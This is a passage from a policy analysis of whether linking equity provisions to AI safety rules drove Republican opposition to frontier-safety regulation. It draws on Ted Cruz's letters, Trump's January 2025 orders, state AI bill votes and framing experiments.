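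The committee met on 31 July to amend and vote on a batch of AI bills. The Future of AI Innovation Act mattered most for frontier safety, because it would have written the AI Safety Institute into law, so that a new president could not simply abolish it. Axios (2024) reported the day before that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the whole bill.

Cruz's opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee's Republicans released as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, was mostly about regulatory capture, in which big companies use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. He also warned at some length that heavy rules would hand the lead to China. In one sentence he mocked a new bureaucracy that would protect Americans from disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". A listener would have come away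 thinking that extinction, like bias, was an exaggerated fear. But Cruz also dismissed extinction for a separate reason, which was that nobody had ever seen AI do such damage. And he named cybersecurity as a risk worth guarding against now.

He was blunter about the institute itself. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quotes his charge that the bill would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by political staff from the White House and people from big technology companies. He also complained that NIST's new guidance on generative AI listed misinformation, environmental effects and systemic bias among the risks. He could use NIST's work on bias as part of his case against a safety-testing body because both were in the same agency.

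The committee rejected several of Cruz's amendments against the Biden order but adopted one against equity language. MeriTalk describes it as an instruction that federal AI policy should not teach that one race or sex is superior, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. That is hard to vote against. Transformer quotes a more consequential part, which would have barred agencies from saying that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". The bill authorising the institute passed by voice vote with the amendment included, according to Hill Heat's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee* (2024).

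The bill's sponsors included three Republicans, Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker. Blackburn, a conservative from Tennessee, promoted it in her office's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), which lists the authorisation of the AI Safety Institute among the bill's benefits and presents the bill as a way to keep America ahead. John Thune, who would soon lead the Senate Republicans, got his own AI accountability bill through the same session. In his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), he called for "basic rules of the road" along with limits on government intervention.

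The committee removed the equity language and kept the safety body, which is roughly what policymakers should have done from the start, according to the coupling argument. But the Republican sponsors had signed on before the amendment, so the institute's association with equity evidently hadn't deterred them. If spillover was occurring in the summer of 2024, it affected some Republicans on the committee but not others. This evidence is limited because a voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, and the bill never became law. The institute was also easier to support than a mandatory reporting duty because its tests were voluntary.

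### "Woke AI 'safety' standards"

Cruz made the link between equity and frontier safety most directly in a letter to Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, on 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. He asked what part RAND had played in writing the Biden order, especially the frontier-safety rules in Section 4. He described the section as a plan to control speech and wrote that companies would have to report how well their models conformed with "NIST's woke AI 'safety' standards".

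Section 4 doesn't contain the words "equity" or "bias", so Cruz based his "woke" charge on Kamala Harris's London speech instead. He quoted her definition of AI risk, including the phrase "our most vulnerable populations", and presented it as the definition behind NIST's standards. His footnote for the quotation cites Chen's essay *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, in which an ethics advocate had warned his own side against the safety label. At least one senator's office had therefore noticed the speech and used it much as a critic of tying AI safety to equity would have feared.

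This is the best single piece of evidence for spillover. A leading Republican used the vice president's own definition to attach an equity label to the testing of frontier models. He then attacked people who work on catastrophic risk. He pointed out that Matheny was a trustee of the AI company Anthropic's oversight body, and that Open Philanthropy, the foundation Moskovitz funds, had given RAND $16 million, largely for work on risks from advanced AI.

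Even so, "woke" appears only once in the letter, which is several pages long. Most of it is about misinformation, including posts about climate change and the theory that COVID came from a laboratory. Cruz's main charge against RAND was that it had helped the administration censor social media and would now help it censor AI. He was writing less than two months before an election in which Harris was the Democratic candidate, and he noted that technology leaders were funding her campaign. He had opposed the reporting duty in July, citing cost and regulatory capture, so Harris's definition probably gave him a better way to argue for a position he already held.

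On 21 November, after the election, Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, should have registered as a foreign agent. In the letter, which is also on the Senate Commerce Committee's site, he wrote that the group "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". As evidence, he cited its website, which listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI.

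Other parts of the same letter undercut this. Cruz complained that the centre was co-hosting a conference on "frontier AI safety frameworks" and that NIST cited it repeatedly in draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use models, which is work on catastrophic harm. He also claimed that people who worry about AI safety define it as disinformation, "bias and underrepresentation" and environmental risk. His source was an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which covers those subjects but also biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which Cruz left out. Someone who knew the field only from his letter would think "AI safety" meant left-wing social policy.

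It is hard to tell whether Cruz believed this or just found it useful. Either way, his letters are evidence of what other Republicans heard. A junior senator or state legislator who had never read Section 4 might well have trusted his description of it and so opposed frontier-safety rules because of equity, even if that was not Cruz's own reason.

In December 2024, the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a report on federal AI policy. Its title suggests the same concern with censorship that Trump raised in his Iowa speech. Once Trump was in office, Cruz focused more of his criticism on equity. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he accused the Future of Privacy Forum, described there as a "woke AI nonprofit", of promoting rules that would embed diversity principles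 in AI code. The forum works on privacy, so his accusation is little evidence of opposition to frontier safety.

### The January 2025 texts

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other directives. He justified the revocations as a group that day, citing diversity, equity and inclusion first, then the border and climate policy, and gave no reason specific to AI.

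Trump gave his reasons on AI three days after revoking the Biden order, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Its title, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", is about burdens, but in the second sentence he says that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", before turning to the policies he is revoking. No other Republican text of the period gives anything like equity such a prominent place.

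The fact sheet that accompanied the order reverses the emphasis. The opening part of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) is entirely about burdens on business and government control. In it, Trump's staff complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for companies that would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. Ideological bias doesn't come up until the second part, where it gets one 15-word sentence in a text of nearly 500 words. Free speech comes in the last line. The fact sheet says a lot about American dominance but doesn't name China.

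According to the Republican platform, Biden's dangerous order hinders innovation and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. One sentence in the fact sheet repeats this almost word for word, but replaces "Radical Leftwing ideas" with "onerous and unnecessary government control". Perhaps Trump's staff thought that companies and reporters would respond better to a complaint about control. Or perhaps they saw little difference between the two phrases, in which case the platform's phrase was never really about equity.

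Outside observers of the repeal didn't put equity first either. Eric Gastfriend, who runs the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told reporters that agencies had already frozen their work under the Biden order after Trump repealed it. His organisation's statement, quoted in Fortune, described Trump's top priority on AI as "out-innovating the rest of the world".

### Which reasons came first

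Nine of these texts are short enough to sort sentence by sentence. The table counts complaints about regulatory capture under burdens on business, because the alleged victims are smaller companies, and complaints about "ideological bias" under equity.

| Text | First reason | Other main reasons | Space given to equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's pledge in Iowa, December 2023 | Speech | None reported | None |
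| The Federalist, April 2024 | Burden on business | Overreach, speech | Part of one paragraph, on Gemini |
| Cruz's letter to Raimondo, 1 July 2024 | Burden on business | Overreach | Part of one sentence |
| Republican Party platform, July 2024 | Burden on business | Speech | Three words at most |
| Cruz's opening statement, 31 July 2024 | Burden on business | China | Two words in a list |
| Cruz's letter to RAND, September 2024 | Speech | Burden on business, overreach | One adjective and a quotation from Harris |
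| Cruz's letter to Garland, November 2024 | Burden on business | Speech, overreach, China | Phrases in about six sentences |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Equity | Burden on business | One sentence |
| White House fact sheet, January 2025 | Burden on business | American dominance, speech | One sentence |

Burden on business comes first in six of the nine texts, speech in two and equity in one. Equity doesn't get the most space in any of them. The sample is small, and it is lopsided because Cruz wrote four of the texts and Trump or his White House produced three. It also leaves out the critics of the Defense Production Act, who would have added complaints about overreach, and the general order of 20 January, which would have added complaints about equity.

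The sorting depends most on how complaints about speech are separated from complaints about equity. When Gemini declines to draw a white family, one critic will call it censorship and another will call it anti-white bias. Much of the censorship complaint was about other subjects. The suppressed posts that Cruz describes in the RAND letter are about climate change and the origin of COVID, and Republicans would have been angry about those even if nobody had tried to reduce bias in AI. A defender of the coupling argument could still say that "censorship" was often the respectable word for a complaint about equity. Counting the two together brings the total to three out of nine first reasons, which is still half the count for business.

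Cruz's stated objections also varied with his audience. In four texts about the same policy, all within five months, he wrote to the Commerce Secretary about staffing and costs, told a committee handling industry bills about capture and China, accused a think tank with federal misinformation contracts of censorship, and asked the Attorney General about foreign agents. No single objection can be assumed to be the reason he opposed the policy. Together they suggest that he had already decided to oppose it and was choosing the complaint that best suited each recipient.

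The texts are fairly good evidence that Republicans had an argument about equity, thought it would work on some audiences, and usually put another argument ahead of it. They don't show whether the order would have survived without Section 7, because people can give different reasons to different audiences without revealing their real one. Trump's advisers may have written about burdens while caring mostly about "woke AI", or the reverse.

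## State bills with and without equity provisions

Politicians' votes are better evidence than their speeches of which parts of AI rules matter to them. Congress has passed very little on AI, but state legislatures have voted on bills against biased software, bills that only require companies to disclose information and, since 2024, bills on catastrophic risk. If equity provisions make AI rules look Democratic, Republicans should oppose bills that contain them more often than similar bills that don't.

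Jacobson and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern in state AI policy between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed legislators, then traced how Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed some of the country's first AI regulations, reviewing testimony and votes at each stage.

### What legislators told the researchers

The survey was emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices took part, a response rate of about 2 percent. The replies came from 44 states, with none from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. The sample was similar to the full population in sex, seniority and chamber. But people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than those who ignore it, and demographic checks can't correct for that.

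Nearly all respondents (96 percent) said AI needed careful management, and 65 percent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant gap between the parties. The parties also did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45 percent of respondents supported. They disagreed more about how formal the rules should be and about particular uses of AI.

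| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: predictive policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
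| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support legislation that would give government more AI expertise and capacity. An AI safety institute does this, so the gap alone is reason to expect somewhat less Republican support for one, whatever its policy on discrimination. When legislators ranked the groups that policymakers should listen to, Republicans put private companies much higher than Democrats did.

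Legislators seem to have judged predictive policing and autonomous weapons by what they already thought about the police and the armed forces. The parties split by 33 points on predictive policing, where the question mentioned that civil rights groups and some researchers thought it simply increased arrests in minority neighbourhoods. But the parties split by 36 points on autonomous weapons, where the question didn't mention race, and by only 12 on automating work, where it did mention inequality. These results fit the theory that a new subject inherits the politics of an older one, but they give no reason to think that equity is especially divisive.

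The study also used a statistical method for finding the few attitudes that underlie many answers. The main one, which accounted for about 54 percent of the variation across 12 questions, ran from enthusiasm for innovation to concern about ethics and support for regulation. Party had little to do with this attitude but was related to a weaker one, which accounted for another 21 percent. In early 2022, then, being a Republican was a fairly weak predictor of whether a legislator worried about AI.

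These numbers are rough because only about 43 Democrats answered, which puts a margin of error of about 15 points on any Democratic percentage. The gaps on policing and weapons are too big to be noise, but the survey could easily have missed a real 10-point gap on whether to regulate now. It also had no questions about catastrophic risk from general-purpose models, which few legislators would have heard of, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the following November.

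### Idaho gives up its bias test

For the case studies, Jacobson and colleagues started from 19 AI measures that states had enacted in those years. Most created task forces or encouraged computer science teaching. The researchers wanted laws that imposed regulations, because the parties usually fight about regulation, and they settled on four cases.

The earliest bill is about software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, which a judge may see when deciding whether to release that person before trial. Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House, took up the subject after hearing news reports that such software might be biased, according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*. In Public News Service's *Bill Clamps Down on "Racially Biased" Algorithms Used in Trials* (2019), he said that some of the programs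 overestimated the risk that Black defendants would reoffend and made far fewer errors about white defendants.

One of the first equity provisions in a state AI bill came from a Republican in Idaho, one of the most Republican states. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bil No. 118* (2019) would have let courts use a tool only if it was "free of bias", meaning that formal testing had shown it to predict equally well for people in protected classes and for everyone else.

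The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) supported Idaho's HB 118 on the grounds that pretrial risk assessment tools perpetuated racial bias in the justice system. The bill also won support from the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group that scores bills on how well they fit its principles. In *House Bill 118*, Haunschild (2019) gave it the foundation's rating of +1 for increasing public access to information, while the bias test was still in the text.

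The test drew two kinds of objection in committee. One representative denied that the tools were biased on grounds such as nationality. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, said the existing bail system was already unfair to people without money, and that legislators were about to block a reform because of a theoretical problem with algorithms.

During the hearing, Chaney and his main ally, Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, shifted their argument to emphasise that companies were treating their formulas as trade secrets, so a defendant couldn't find out how much weight the software gave each fact about him. Clayton told the committee to make the tools public even if it could do nothing about racial bias. The bill narrowly passed the committee, and Chaney then moved to replace its text. The new text, in the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B.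 No. 118* (2019), begins by requiring all such tools to be transparent. According to the Idaho Legislature, the bill then passed the House 66–2 and the Senate 33–0, and the House approved the final version 60–0.

A Republican's bill won much more support from other Republicans after he took out the part about bias. This is useful evidence for the coupling argument because the sponsor stayed the same while the equity content changed.

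He also made the bill less restrictive, though. The bias test could have kept tools out of court altogether, and legislators doubted that anyone could carry it out properly. Under a transparency rule, a company can comply and keep selling its software. The bill also had a business interest behind it, because Clayton's members insure bail bonds and lose money when a judge uses a score to release someone without bail. Republican votes must have been easier to get when an industry that feared competition from AI was asking for the regulation.

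Chaney still cared about racial bias after he stopped asking the legislature to vote on whether it existed. He told MuckRock that he would rather see the tools disappear than have courts use biased ones, and that he hoped watchdogs would use the openness the legislature then approved to expose any bias.

### Illinois asks employers to report race

Illinois passed a law on AI in hiring in 2019 and added to it two years later. The original law required employers that used AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants, explain how the software worked and get their consent. The bill passed the House 101–3 and the Senate 58–0, and the House agreed to the final text 115–0, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan (*IL HB2557*, 2019).

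One of the few opponents was Mary Flowers, a Democrat who thought the bill did too little about race. She argued that a consent form would give employers cover for not hiring minorities, and she called the practice "racist artificial intelligence", according to TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing*. Jacobson and colleagues take her point seriously and suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accepted it hoping to avoid further steps.

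The second step came in 2021 with House Bill 53. Employers that let AI alone decide who gets an in-person interview would have to report the race and ethnicity of the people they screened and hired, and the state would check the figures for racial bias. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Connor's measure to eliminate racial bias in AI hiring processes*, the bill's Senate sponsor also presented it as a measure against racial bias.

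Jacobson and colleagues describe a partisan debate and an emerging partisan vote. That description fits the Senate but overstates the division in the House. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53* (2021), the bill cleared its House committee 12–0 and passed the House 112–5 on the consent calendar, a list for bills expected to be uncontroversial. Republicans held 45 House seats, so at least 39 of them must have voted for it. Members don't study every bill on a consent calendar, so the vote is weaker evidence of approval than it looks, but they could have objected to a bill about race and hardly any did. The Senate was more divided, voting 43–11.

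The Republicans who objected complained about the burden on small businesses. Another Republican, Representative Wheeler, replied that employers would need no licence, fee or certificate and would only have to send in some basic data. Again, the equity content and the burden on business rose together, so we can't tell from the votes which of them lost the bill Republican support. But the loss was small. In 2021 most Illinois House Republicans still voted for a bill whose entire purpose was to find out whether AI discriminated by race.

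### Colorado votes twice

Colorado produced the sharpest contrast, and the one that a defender of the coupling argument would most like to use.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) bars insurers from using outside data, algorithms and predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Insurers must also test for such discrimination, keep a programme for managing the risk and have their chief risk officer attest to it. All 25 sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021). The House passed the bill 41–23, when Democrats held 41 seats. The Senate passed it 21–14, when Republicans held 15 seats, so at least one Republican voted for it, but the vote was otherwise on party lines.

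From the start, legislators debated whether insurance discriminated by race, whether AI had anything to do with it, and whether competition between insurers would fix the problem without a law.

A year later many of the same people voted on facial recognition. The Denver Gazette's *State Senate approves restricting facial recognition technology in Colorado* (2022) describes a bill to limit its use by police and other government agencies and keep it out of public schools until 2025. Witnesses discussed racial bias, among other problems. This time Republicans split. LegiScan's *CO SB113* (2022) lists final votes of 53–12 in the House and 28–7 in the Senate, so at least 12 of the 24 House Republicans must have supported the bill. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022) shows seven Republican senators on each side, though it probably lists as a Democrat one senator who didn't switch parties until that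 August. Jacobson and colleagues note that the supporters included some vocal opponents of the insurance law.

Republicans rejected the 2021 bill, which was all about discrimination, and accepted the one where discrimination was one concern among several. The witness lists suggest that they opposed the 2021 bill because it regulated business, rather than because of its focus on discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for large exemptions. Twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. Fights over business regulation usually divide witnesses this way, and Republicans would probably have sided with the insurers on a bill unrelated to discrimination.

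The facial-recognition bill had hardly any organised opposition. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB22-113* (2022) lists two opponents at the main House hearing: a trade group for security companies and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces. Clearview was only five years old and had little lobbying experience. Six academics supported the bill, and the state's association of police chiefs favoured a pause on buying more of the technology. The bill also restricted the government rather than private companies, the kind of restriction Republicans find easiest to support.

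The two bills differed in their treatment of race, the industry opposition they faced and the target of the rule, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these three factors. The 2022 law is evidence against one version of the argument, that any mention of racial bias is enough to drive Republicans away. It combined concerns about discrimination with concerns about surveillance and privacy, and at least half of the Republicans in each chamber voted for it.

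### What the four cases leave out

The researchers chose four enacted laws because enacted laws leave fuller records, and they acknowledge that this hides bills that partisanship killed. This is a serious gap for the coupling argument. An equity bill can pass in a state with a Democratic majority with almost no Republican votes, as Colorado's insurance law did, but the same bill would die in committee in a state with a Republican majority. The sample therefore omits any AI bills that failed because Republicans disliked their equity provisions, as well as any equity-free bills that failed because industry disliked them.

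The cases also can't show whether there was spillover, because the last of them became law more than a year before the Biden order and none concerned catastrophic risk. At most, they test whether equity provisions make an AI rule look partisan. They suggest that such provisions often do, particularly when a bill's supporters ask legislators to agree that racial bias is the problem. They also suggest that a rule can look partisan because it puts a heavy burden on an organised industry.

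### Bills since the Biden order

Later bills fill part of the gap, since several deal with catastrophic risk and contain almost nothing about equity.

| Bill | Main content | Votes | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Duty of care to prevent discrimination by AI in hiring, housing, lending and similar decisions | Largely on party lines; only Democratic sponsors | A Democratic governor signed it; legislators delayed it in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower law in 2026 |
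| Texas HB 149 (2025) | Ban on AI built with intent to discriminate, and on some other misuses | House 146–3, Senate 31–0 | A Republican governor signed it |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, audits and a shutdown capability for the largest models | Senate 32–1 at first, 30–9 on the final text; Assembly 48–16 | A Democratic governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Senate 29–8 on the final text | The same governor signed it |
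| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety plans and incident reports; at first also a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | A Democratic governor signed it after legislators agreed to weaken it |

### Discrimination bills in Colorado and Texas

Colorado's 2024 law extended the idea behind its insurance law to most of the economy. Companies that made or used AI for important decisions about people had to take reasonable care to protect them from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact as well as deliberate bias. Most Republicans voted against the bill.

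Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, also had doubts. When he signed the law, he sent legislators a letter asking them to change it before it took effect. He worried about its effect on the state's technology companies, and pointed out that discrimination law usually forbids intentional conduct, whereas this bill regulated results regardless of intent. In August 2025 legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, and in 2026 they replaced it with one that relies mainly on telling people when software has influenced a decision about them. A Democratic state needed little Republican help to decide that its own equity law was too hard to carry out.

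Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, saying that it would burden AI companies, especially small ones, and that the state would lose jobs and investment. His stated reasons resemble Polis's.

In Texas, the process was much like Idaho's. Republican representative Giovanni Capriglione published a draft in late 2024 that borrowed heavily from Colorado, including a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Business groups and conservatives objected. The bill he introduced the following March dropped most of the duties on private companies, and it passed almost unanimously. It still forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, but it specifies that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent.

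Texas Republicans voted for an AI law with an anti-discrimination clause in spring 2025, a few months after Trump had revoked the Biden order and denounced diversity programmes across the government. They would accept a ban on deliberate discrimination, which conservatives have long been comfortable with, but not a duty to look for unequal results. If that distinction holds elsewhere, "equity provisions" is too broad a category for the argument, because the provisions that cause partisan trouble are those based on disparate impact. Those provisions are also more expensive for companies, since a business can avoid deliberate discrimination without testing anything. Even a near-perfect contrast between two versions of one bill therefore can't separate objections to equity from objections to cost.

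### SB 1047 and its Democratic opponents

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same computing threshold as in the Biden order. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Wang describes the bill's idea of safety as preventing such disasters, including human extinction.

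SB 1047 had very little equity content, so an opponent who wanted to call it a diversity measure would have had almost nothing to quote. The word "equitable" appears in the section on a public computing cluster, describing the kind of AI the cluster should support. The bill did not require developers to test for bias. It had a slight connection to equity through one of its sponsors, Encode Justice, which began as a youth campaign against risk-scoring software in California's courts.

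Republicans had an early chance to oppose the bill in May 2024, almost seven months after the Biden order, when the California Senate passed it 32–1. At most one Republican voted no. Some senators didn't vote, which in California is often a way to withhold support without openly opposing a bill, so the result doesn't prove that Republicans were enthusiastic. Still, the vote is hard to reconcile with the idea that the phrase "AI safety" already repelled them.

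The serious opposition came over the summer, much of it from Democrats. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, opposed it too. So did OpenAI, Google, Meta and a number of venture capitalists, who said it would drive developers out of the state and make it risky to publish models for others to modify. Support didn't follow party lines either. Elon Musk, by then campaigning for Trump, said that California should probably pass the bill.

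In August, Wiener conceded a proposed state agency for frontier models, removed criminal penalties for lying to it, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Although the bill was now milder and contained no more about equity than before, the number of senators voting against it rose from one to nine in the final 30–9 vote. The most likely reason is industry's campaign and the publicity around it.

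Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it would apply strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. These may not have been his real reasons, since he also had the state's largest industry to think about. But a rule based on critical decisions and sensitive data is the kind equity advocates usually ask for.

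Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley congresswoman and the top Democrat on the House Science Committee, complained in a letter to Wiener that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, including discrimination. Leaving equity out thus gave at least one influential Democrat a reason to object. It may not have been her main reason, since she also made technical objections and worried about the effect on open models. Even so, her letter makes it more likely that a Biden order without Section 7 would have lost some support on the left.

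The SB 1047 fight is some evidence against the coupling argument. It shows that a frontier-safety bill can provoke a fierce campaign without equity provisions, and that opponents could succeed by talking about innovation and open models, without needing the word "woke". That makes it more plausible that the Biden order's reporting duty would have had powerful opponents in any form.

The fight over SB 1047 is weaker evidence about Republicans, the subject of the argument. Democrats controlled both chambers of the California legislature by large margins, so neither side had much reason to fight for Republican votes. Pelosi's objections don't show what a Republican senator from Texas would have thought of the same bill. A defender of the argument can say that Democrats opposed SB 1047 and Republicans in Washington opposed frontier-safety rules for different reasons, and nothing in the California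 record rules that out.

### Narrow safety bills with Republican votes

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice after the veto, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. The new bill dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and let employees raise safety concerns. It keeps the section on the public computing cluster, with its one mention of equitable AI. The AI company Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. Neither bill had any real equity content, so something else must explain why Newsom signed one and vetoed the other. The obvious candidate is SB 53's lighter burden on companies.

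New York's RAISE Act is a better test of Republican opinion, because the version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The state Senate passed it 58–1. Republicans held 22 of the 63 seats, so at least 17 of them voted for it. The Assembly passed it 119–22, and a good number of Republicans must have voted for it there too. Once more, a Democratic governor under pressure from industry weakened a frontier-safety rule, when Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought the bill closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

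These votes support the claim that frontier-safety rules do better without equity provisions. Colorado's broad discrimination bill passed largely on party lines, while New York's strict bill on catastrophic risk won the votes of most Republicans in the state Senate. But the votes weaken the claim that dislike of equity provisions spread to everything called AI safety. By the time New York voted in June 2025, Ted Cruz had been attacking "woke AI 'safety' standards" for nine months and Trump had revoked the Biden order, so any spillover should have shown up in the votes of New York's Republican senators. The votes also give little support to the strong version of the coupling argument, in which coupling caused most Republican opposition to frontier-safety rules, because there was so little such opposition in these legislatures.

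The votes in Albany may not reflect Republican views elsewhere. Republicans in New York and California are a minority in Democratic states, and many are more moderate than the party's leaders in Washington. A minority legislator may also vote for a popular-sounding bill that is going to pass anyway, especially if party leaders haven't made it a priority. National Republicans have objected much more to state AI laws and have tried to override them through federal law. The state votes are good evidence that ordinary Republican legislators were not firmly opposed to frontier-safety rules, but they can't show what motivated the much smaller group of people who wrote federal policy.

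None of the five bills combines serious equity provisions with serious frontier-safety rules, as the Biden order did. The Colorado and Texas bills address discrimination, while the California and New York bills address catastrophic risk. Testing the argument would require comparing the vote on the RAISE Act with a vote on the same bill plus a section on algorithmic bias, but New York's senators never voted on such a version.

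## Experiments and opinion surveys on equity framing and party

New York's senators never voted on a second version of the RAISE Act, but researchers can write several versions of a policy, show each to a randomly chosen group, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between them must come from the wording. The experiments most relevant to equity are about wages, taxes, health care and prisons, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

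### Arguments about race and class

In 2021 two Yale political scientists, Micah English and Joshua Kalla, tested whether Democrats lose support when they present economic policies as racial justice. Slow Boring's *If you want to talk about racism, talk about racism* lists the six policies in their study: a $15 minimum wage, forgiving $50,000 of student debt, looser housing rules, the Green New Deal, Medicare for All and marijuana reform.

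*A new study involving 5,089 participants finds that anti-racism does not hurt* (Semrau 2021) describes a study in which participants read policy descriptions that were either neutral or made an argument about class, race or both, then rated their support on a seven-point scale. Across the whole sample, the class argument raised support by 0.09 points, while the race and combined arguments had no significant effect. Among Democrats, the class and combined arguments both raised support. Among Republicans, the combined argument lowered support and the class argument made no difference. None of the arguments changed support among independents.

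These effects are small. English and Kalla also measured the share of people who supported a policy at all. Jabberwocking's *Should Democrats Emphasize Racial Justice?* quotes their finding that the class argument raised that share by 2.1 percentage points and that neither of the other arguments had a detectable effect.

The paper's closing claim that "racial framing generally decreases support for progressive policies" encouraged many readers to draw a stronger conclusion. Teixeira (2021), in *The Negative Payoff to Racial Framing of Policy Issues*, quotes it as proof that Democrats should stop attaching the word "equity" to virtually everything. Brock-Petroshius and Gilens (2025), in *Race- and Class-Based Messaging and Anti-Carceral Policy Support*, explain that the claim came from comparing race arguments with class arguments. The class argument raised support among both white and Black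 respondents, but the race argument did so only among Black respondents, so a campaigner who talks about race instead of class gives up the gain among white people. That is a fair reason to prefer class arguments. But the coupling argument depends on whether mentioning race lowers support compared with not mentioning it, and the average effect of mentioning race was about zero.

The drop among Republicans is closer to what the coupling argument predicts, but it is weak evidence. Testing three arguments on the whole sample and on three party groups makes twelve comparisons, so one false positive wouldn't be surprising. The only drop Semrau reports also came from the combined argument, which is odd because one would expect race alone to put Republicans off at least as much.

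Slow Boring points out that English and Kalla studied what happens when a politician brings race into a policy that isn't about race. They didn't test policies against discrimination. A duty to report training runs isn't about race either, so their experiment is a decent model of Harris's London speech, which used the same word for bioweapons and biased facial recognition. It is a poorer model of the Biden order, because Section 7 contained actual measures on discrimination, which Republicans might have disliked however they were justified. The experiment may therefore understate the support lost by putting both kinds of rule in one text.

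Brock-Petroshius and Gilens reviewed earlier studies and report that a brief cue linking a policy to a racial group usually lowers support for it, while statistics about racial gaps either lower support or have no effect. They thought richer arguments might do better, so in 2023 they tested four messages in favour of relying less on police and prisons on 2,320 voters in Los Angeles County. Messages about both race and class worked best overall, but no message significantly moved white or Asian respondents. Among people with high racial resentment, support was lower with all four messages, though not by enough to rule out chance.

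### The same message under two presidents

*Race, redistribution, and partisanship* (Ali, Beramendi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating racial framing from party. It surveyed 2,700 people in six states in October 2020, when the Trump administration was handing out generous pandemic relief. Each person read one of three versions of a short message about COVID-19, which differed in a single sentence. The control group read that the disease's impact varied between communities, a second group that it fell disproportionately on Black and Hispanic communities, and a third that it fell disproportionately on poor ones. Everyone then gave their views on seven policies, including a wealth tax and higher income taxes on households earning above $200,000.

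The sentence about Black and Hispanic communities lowered support for the wealth tax by about 5 percentage points and for the income tax by about 4. The decline was about 8 points larger among Republicans than among everyone else, a marginally significant difference. The sentence about poor communities, which didn't mention race, had no such effect on Republican views of the taxes, but it lowered Republican support for free universal health insurance by about 12 points more than other people's.

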